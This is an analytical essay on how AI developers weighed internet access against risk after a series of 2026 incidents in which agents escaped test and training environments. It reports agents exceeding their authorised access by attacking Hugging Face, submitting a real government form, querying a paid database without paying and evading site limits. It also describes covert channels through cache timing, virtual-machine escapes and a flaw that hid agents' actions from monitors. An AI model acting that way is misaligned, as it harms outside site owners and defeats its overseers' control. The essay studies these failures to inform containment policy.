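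Failures also surfaced early, as Hilton expected, and most of the known damage was limited or reversible. Christiano had predicted that examples of reward hacking in a successor to WebGPT would teach the field a lot while doing almost no direct harm. The harm turned out to be greater, and much of it fell on companies that had not agreed to take part. Developers were also slow to learn the lessons. The WebGPT paper had warned in 2021 about live access during training, and staff at OpenAI noticed agents misusing the package store weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Still, if developers had kept every model offline until 2026, they might have learned the same lessons later from stronger models.

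Christiano's claim that isolation does little to contain a really dangerous model has been only partly tested, because the environments that agents escaped from had openings. After closing them, OpenAI set teams of its best hacking models to search for new ones. According to the company's statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the models found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. They did find ways out of virtual machines, which are supposed to separate an agent from the computer it runs on. They also found that agents could pass messages by changing the contents of a processor's cache, its small fast memory, and timing how long data took to load. This suggests that good isolation can hold today's models, but only narrowly. The statement also doesn't rule out routes that are difficult or conspicuous,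 and a stronger model might manage the difficult ones.

Christiano's conclusion depends on companies building smarter models to compensate for withheld access, but nobody has tested whether they do. In 2022 Habryka also feared that AI companies planned to keep misaligned models isolated and have them do alignment research. Christiano rejected that plan and said developers should build AI that wouldn't betray them if it had the chance. Both would presumably want isolation to be a second line of defence. Anthropic now takes a similar position. According to The Tribune, it thinks alignment training alone may not prevent unintended actions.

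### Training, testing and use

Much of the disagreement in 2022 came from treating internet access during training and during use as a single decision. One participant thought OpenAI's alignment research plan was to train a model without the internet and add access when people use it. Habryka said a lot of his objection was to live access during training, and that it made little sense to train a model online, then disconnect it and hope it was safe.

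The case for withholding internet access is strongest during training. If an agent gets around a restriction and earns a reward, the policy gradient makes it more likely to do so again, and training involves an enormous number of attempts. Training on stored web pages removes most opportunities to do this, but the pages go out of date and can't respond in ways their makers didn't foresee, so the agent may be worse at using real websites. A model trained entirely on an imitation of the web may also treat the real web as another imitation. Claude models made this mistake in 2026 and carried on with attacks they might otherwise have stopped. It isn't known whether offline training makes the mistake more common, but developers should check.

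During testing, the model's weights don't change, so a successful escape doesn't become a habit unless the developer later trains on the record of it. But testers often switch off safeguards, which makes isolation especially important in tests of hacking. Isolation is less suitable for finding out how an agent treats real websites. To show that safeguards work on the live internet, a developer will eventually have to test them there, preferably with the safeguards on, a person watching and the site owners' consent.

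Withholding internet access from a deployed agent removes much of the benefit, so it makes more sense to restrict the agent to the sites and accounts that a task requires. Training a model offline also doesn't stop attackers from planting instructions on the pages that a customer's agent reads. If the developer kept the model offline until its release, the customer may be the first to see how it reacts to such instructions, while it has access to a real mailbox.

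## How developers have weighed usefulness against risk

Developers have mostly given five reasons for connecting their models to the internet and to computers:

- Current models are too weak to do serious harm.
- An early release teaches lessons while little is at stake.
- Users benefit.
- Competitors will go ahead anyway.
- Safeguards can improve along with the models.

The weakness of current models is a reason to accept a risk only until a stronger model arrives, and for hacking, that happened in 2026. By the end of October, OpenAI was training its most advanced models without live internet access and Anthropic had cut its internal evaluations off from the internet, though customers' agents could still use it.

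### GPT-4, computer use and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a report on the model's tests and risks. The card relied partly on evidence that the model was weak. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, had found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources on its own. The testers had used early versions and couldn't train the model further, so someone with more access might have got more out of it. At this stage OpenAI treated competition as a danger of the release rather than a reason for it. It feared that GPT-4 would speed up a race between companies, and the forecasters it had recruited expected that delaying the release by another six months would reduce that effect. OpenAI released GPT-4 anyway, and nine days later it announced plugins, which it justified mainly by their usefulness.

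Anthropic gave the clearest argument for early release when it launched computer use in October 2024. It judged that Claude did not yet pose catastrophic risks, and that adding the ability then was better than first adding it to a much more dangerous model. Claude was still clumsy at using computers. Working from screenshots, it completed 14.9% of the tasks in the original OSWorld benchmark, where people complete over 70%. Anthropic had also kept the model off the internet for safety while training it to use a computer. The model practised on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and could then operate others.

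By July 2025, OpenAI was less sure that its models were too weak to be dangerous. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, which activated extra safeguards. OpenAI also limited the agent's command-line network access to GET requests for downloading images, certain datasets and related information. The company switched off ChatGPT's memory so that attackers couldn't use planted instructions to extract stored information. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, the agent paused if the user became inactive.

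The test results suggest how much risk OpenAI was willing to accept. In its visual browser, the agent ignored 95% of irrelevant planted instructions, compared with 89% for the later version of Operator. But it resisted only 67% of attacks that required it to retrieve sensitive data, compared with 75% for Operator. It correctly refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, compared with 98% for Operator. The figures for planted instructions are for the model alone, and OpenAI was counting on its filters, its limits on access and the user's confirmation to stop many of the attacks that the model missed. In the tests, the agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction.

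OpenAI introduced most of the limits on access "at launch" and said it might revisit them. This is a reasonable way to release a product, but if a developer gives the agent more access each time safeguards improve, the risk may not fall.

### The decisions of 2026

| Date | What the developer stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI: work on its model Astra that didn't meet new security controls | Astra work that met them |
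| 18 August (announced) | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release; its largest planned training run of this kind | Smaller training runs and tests |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training of its most advanced models | Products already released |
| Late September (reported) | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on other models |
| 9 October | Anthropic: live internet access in internal evaluations | Customers' internet access |
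| 23 October (announced) | OpenAI: live internet access in frontier training | Customers' internet access |

In a July post about a model that could work for long periods, OpenAI still argued that lessons from deployment could strengthen its safeguards before it expanded access. That works only if the developer applies the lessons in time. The same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face through a package store that staff had already seen agents misuse. OpenAI had kept the store reachable so that models could install software they needed for their tasks.

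On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the Critical level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI could therefore no longer argue that its models were too weak to be dangerous hackers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the policy required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

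OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). According to Fortune, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but wrote in its own post that the attack was one of two developments that made them more urgent. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, as it later reported in *Path to Astra*.

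The August post also contains OpenAI's fullest argument that safeguards can keep up. The company expects that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models, and that better models will therefore also improve monitoring, alignment and security. In the new monitoring system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. If the total computing power is fixed, monitoring leaves about a sixth less for the activity itself.

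The training run of 20 September tested these plans a month later. The alert came well within the target. But if it belonged to the most serious class, staff stopped the run about two hours too late, a delay that a better monitoring model wouldn't have prevented.

During its second pause, which lasted at most 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments and repaired the weaknesses they found. According to its statement in ETV Bharat, the company has since made such attacks part of its safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can proceed. This is a good use of capable models, but an attacking model may miss some weaknesses or not report ones it finds.

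The shelved release is harder to assess. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) describes the decision as a delay to give OpenAI more time to meet its safety criteria. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, about seven weeks after the first reports. Whether the decision protected customers or only postponed the problem depends on whether the newer models stay within scope more reliably.

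According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic at first said it didn't need a pause like OpenAI's because its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. But on 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It had also built a detector for agents that try to escape a test or unexpectedly obtain internet access. The detector blocks the action before the harness carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person.

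Such a detector probably does little to stop an agent with permitted internet access from submitting a form it shouldn't. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reported that Anthropic extended its cut-off to all internal evaluations when it found cases of this kind. Exame's November article describes a temporary suspension of only some internet-connected tests, so it isn't clear whether the cut-off was still complete by then. Some of the affected websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. According to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*, the disclosures led to a White House directive that AI companies secure their systems, so the companies were also under political pressure.

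Anthropic announced its cut-off two weeks before OpenAI announced offline training, but OpenAI seems to have made the change first. According to OpenAI's statement, the agent of 20 September escaped from an "offline world" of stored pages, so that world must have existed by then. The October post described and defended a policy that was already in force.

### Why customers' agents stay online

OpenAI treats released and unreleased models differently mainly because models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Released products also have filters and monitoring, which were missing in the break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July.

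As Anthropic notes, however, the models in those break-ins had completed their safety training, so that training doesn't make a model safe to connect, and most of the protection has to come from the software around it. Some of the models in the incidents were also already available to customers, including GPT-5.6 Sol when it took part in the attack on Hugging Face and Claude Haiku 4.5 when it sent the false police tip. The important difference was the setting in which the model ran, not whether the developer had released it.

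The settings can also resemble ordinary customer use. In one of Anthropic's October cases, a company researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for work, not testing it. A state agency's public dashboard gave every visitor an access token, and the model used one to query a database without paying the fee. A customer could easily give an agent the same kind of job.

Customers also run far more sessions than developers do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent does something unauthorised in one test session in 10,000 and one customer session in a million. A million test sessions would then produce about 100 incidents, and a billion customer sessions about 1,000. Most of the customers' incidents would probably be smaller, because an agent working for one person usually has narrower access than a group of agents in a hacking test. But the lower rate alone doesn't show that products do less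 harm in total.

The difference in benefits is a more convincing argument. An agent loses much of its value to customers without live access, but a model in training can learn much of the same skill from stored pages. Training is also when a successful escape can become a habit. These are good reasons to disconnect training first, but they don't show that the products are safe enough. That depends on how well the products' safeguards work and how much access each customer gives them.

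A developer's rule for its own evaluations also doesn't apply to others who test its models. Trajectory Labs ran its experiment on the live internet eleven days after Anthropic's announcement, using what it says was Google's released model.

### What offline training may cost

OpenAI acknowledges that live access is useful for teaching a model to browse. To replace it, the company built a large indexed collection of stored pages, along with simulated online environments. How well this works depends partly on how often the collection lacks a page that the agent wants. Suppose a task involves 20 pages and the collection has each one with the same independent probability:

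| Chance that the collection has a page | Chance that it has all 20 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

An agent can often use another page in place of a missing one, so the real loss should be smaller. But pages that change by the hour, require a login or appear only after a search are harder to store and so more likely to be missing, and agents need them for much of their work.

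Forms and accounts have to be simulated. A stored copy of a shop's website can show a box for 80 cents, but somebody has to write the program that takes an order, reduces the stock and sends a confirmation. If the owner of the small firm asks for 500 boxes and the supplier has only 300, a real supplier might offer a substitute or split the delivery. A simulated supplier can respond only in ways its makers thought of, so an agent that has practised only in the simulation may handle a real supplier's reply badly.

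Two earlier results suggest the loss may be moderate. Anthropic's first computer-use model learned offline on a few programs and could then use others, and the LOOP agent improved on apps it hadn't seen in training. Neither was a test of long tasks on the live web. The most useful test would be to train two copies of a model for the same time, one on stored pages and one on live sites, and compare them on new live tasks. Neither company appears to have published such a comparison.

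Early impressions of products are weak evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, thought GPT-6.2 Astra was intelligent but had become less useful in many ways (Zvi, in *AI #197*). This was one user's opinion, and although OpenAI released the model after the change to offline training, nothing published links that change to the decline he described.

The Tribune reports that Anthropic has dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. Offline evaluation has its own drawbacks. Scores from stored pages aren't directly comparable with scores from the live web, so customers may find it harder to compare browsing agents. Developers may also miss problems that arise only on real sites.

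Testing an agent on a copy protects outsiders only if the agent can't reach the original. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a copy of a government form. According to Search Engine Journal, the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model used its live internet connection to submit the real form.

### Why complete isolation is impractical

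A training run that needs nothing from the web still needs connections to other computers. The software has to fetch packages, report progress, record errors and check who is allowed to use the system. Thousands of OpenAI's researchers also change the environments and need to see the results. Each service that does one of these jobs may have its own outside connection, which an agent may be able to use if it takes control of the service.

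After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI removed many such connections but kept some for measurements, logs and identity checks. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's attacking agents then found weaknesses in almost all of these services, which gave them limited internet access. OpenAI says it has since repaired the software and tightened the restrictions. Its network controls are now meant to prevent an agent from gaining unauthorised internet access through a single compromised service.

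The benefit of layered safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. If an agent gets through each of two layers 1% of the time, and the failures are unrelated, it gets through both once in 10,000 attempts. If both layers rely on the same faulty program, it may get through both once in 100 attempts. To estimate the risk, a company needs to know what its layers have in common as well as how many it has.

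Moving researchers into disconnected data centres would remove more routes but, as Steven Adler argued, would be very expensive. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that the OpenAI security engineer who complained in September about simple calls to unplug the models thought isolation was harder than it sounded but still tractable. A company can aim for a few closely watched connections without claiming to have none.

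### Outside checks

METR and Redwood Research did a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026 and published their findings on 22 October, the day before OpenAI's post on containment. The Straits Times reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide many of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

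OpenAI's repairs before the Hugging Face attack failed within days. A developer may believe it has solved a problem when it has only stopped the reported version. An outside reviewer would need to repeat the original test on the repaired system, try variations, and be free to publish any failure.

The review is still better evidence than a company's own assurance, since the reviewers found problems that OpenAI had missed. It probably can't show that OpenAI's current containment works, because the company rebuilt much of it in September. Both companies have promised to let outside evaluators work inside them on an ongoing basis. Mowshowitz was cautious about OpenAI's version, writing that it allowed "at least some form of embedded evaluators". The effect will depend on what the evaluators can see and whether the companies act on their objections.

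### Competitors and money

The argument about competitors is a stronger objection to a long pause than to offline training. Suppose OpenAI is two months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for three. The rival then reaches the same capability first, so the pause delays that capability by only two months, and the rival may be less careful. Offline training slows a developer somewhat and may make its model less skilled, but the developer won't necessarily lose its lead.

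At the August briefing, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was urgent to advance and to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI" (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). In November he instead called for "common limits" across the industry, with progress beyond them to depend on how well developers understand their models' behaviour, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), a partisan site's summary of Axios' reporting. Common limits make sense if competition is what prevents companies from slowing down, because they would apply to all of them at once.

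OpenAI has suggested perplexity as one measure for such limits. Perplexity indicates how uncertain a model is about the next token, and it usually falls as the initial training on text improves. It would be a poor measure of the behaviour in the 2026 incidents, because two models could predict text equally well even if only one had learned to work around restrictions during later reinforcement learning.

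Competition has also weakened Anthropic's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that the company softened this promise in February. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The promise is therefore least likely to apply when the race is closest, which is also when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

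Google, Meta and xAI are harder to compare because they don't appear to have published a rule on live internet access during training or evaluation, though Axios reported in August that all the leading AI companies had signed a letter about pacing AI development. Google has said that Gemini stopped in all three of its break-ins, but that describes the model's behaviour rather than the access Google gives it. The three companies may already train offline without having said so, as OpenAI did for weeks.

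The developers also have a financial interest in where they draw the line. Taking unreleased models offline costs money and time but doesn't affect the products that bring in revenue, whereas disconnecting customers' agents would. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, Anthropic went public on 19 November, shortly after releasing Claude Fable 5.2. A company with new shareholders has more reason to avoid a long delay. Axios reported in August that some existing investors had wanted Anthropic's head to tone down his warnings, although another considered them credible.

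The companies' stated reasons may still be true. OpenAI accepted delays, spent heavily on monitoring and paused twice, which suggests it was not just trying to appear careful. But the pauses were short, and the companies themselves decided when they had done enough.

Withholding a product also doesn't remove all the risk. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios while employees at both companies were debating whether to release their strongest models at all. Most of the 2026 incidents happened during internal work, which supports this point. Anthropic also told Axios that it had delayed a stage of pretraining, the initial training on text, to strengthen security, which addresses the risk earlier than a release decision can.

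### The conditions for going back online

OpenAI says it will keep its rule until its safeguards "justify broader internet access". Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, notes that the company did not say what improvements this would require. Anthropic is keeping its restriction until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It is also extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use. Neither company's condition sets a numerical threshold or gives an outsider the final decision. As of early December, neither company appears to have announced a return to live access.

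A useful condition would be difficult to write. To be 95% confident that an agent gets past its limits in fewer than one training attempt in a million, a developer would need about three million representative attempts without an escape. Even then, ten million attempts at a rate just below one in a million could produce almost ten escapes, and a stronger model might have a higher rate. Although testing can reveal a bad system, it can't easily show that a system is good enough for training on this scale.

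The developer could instead restore access in stages. It might first let agents read a few live sites, with the owners' consent, through a service that can't submit anything, and later let them use test accounts on those sites. At each stage, outside reviewers would try to get past the limits and publish the result. After any unauthorised connection, the developer would return the agents to stored pages until the reviewers had checked the repair. It would also have to repeat the tests for each more capable model, which might get past limits that had stopped the previous one.
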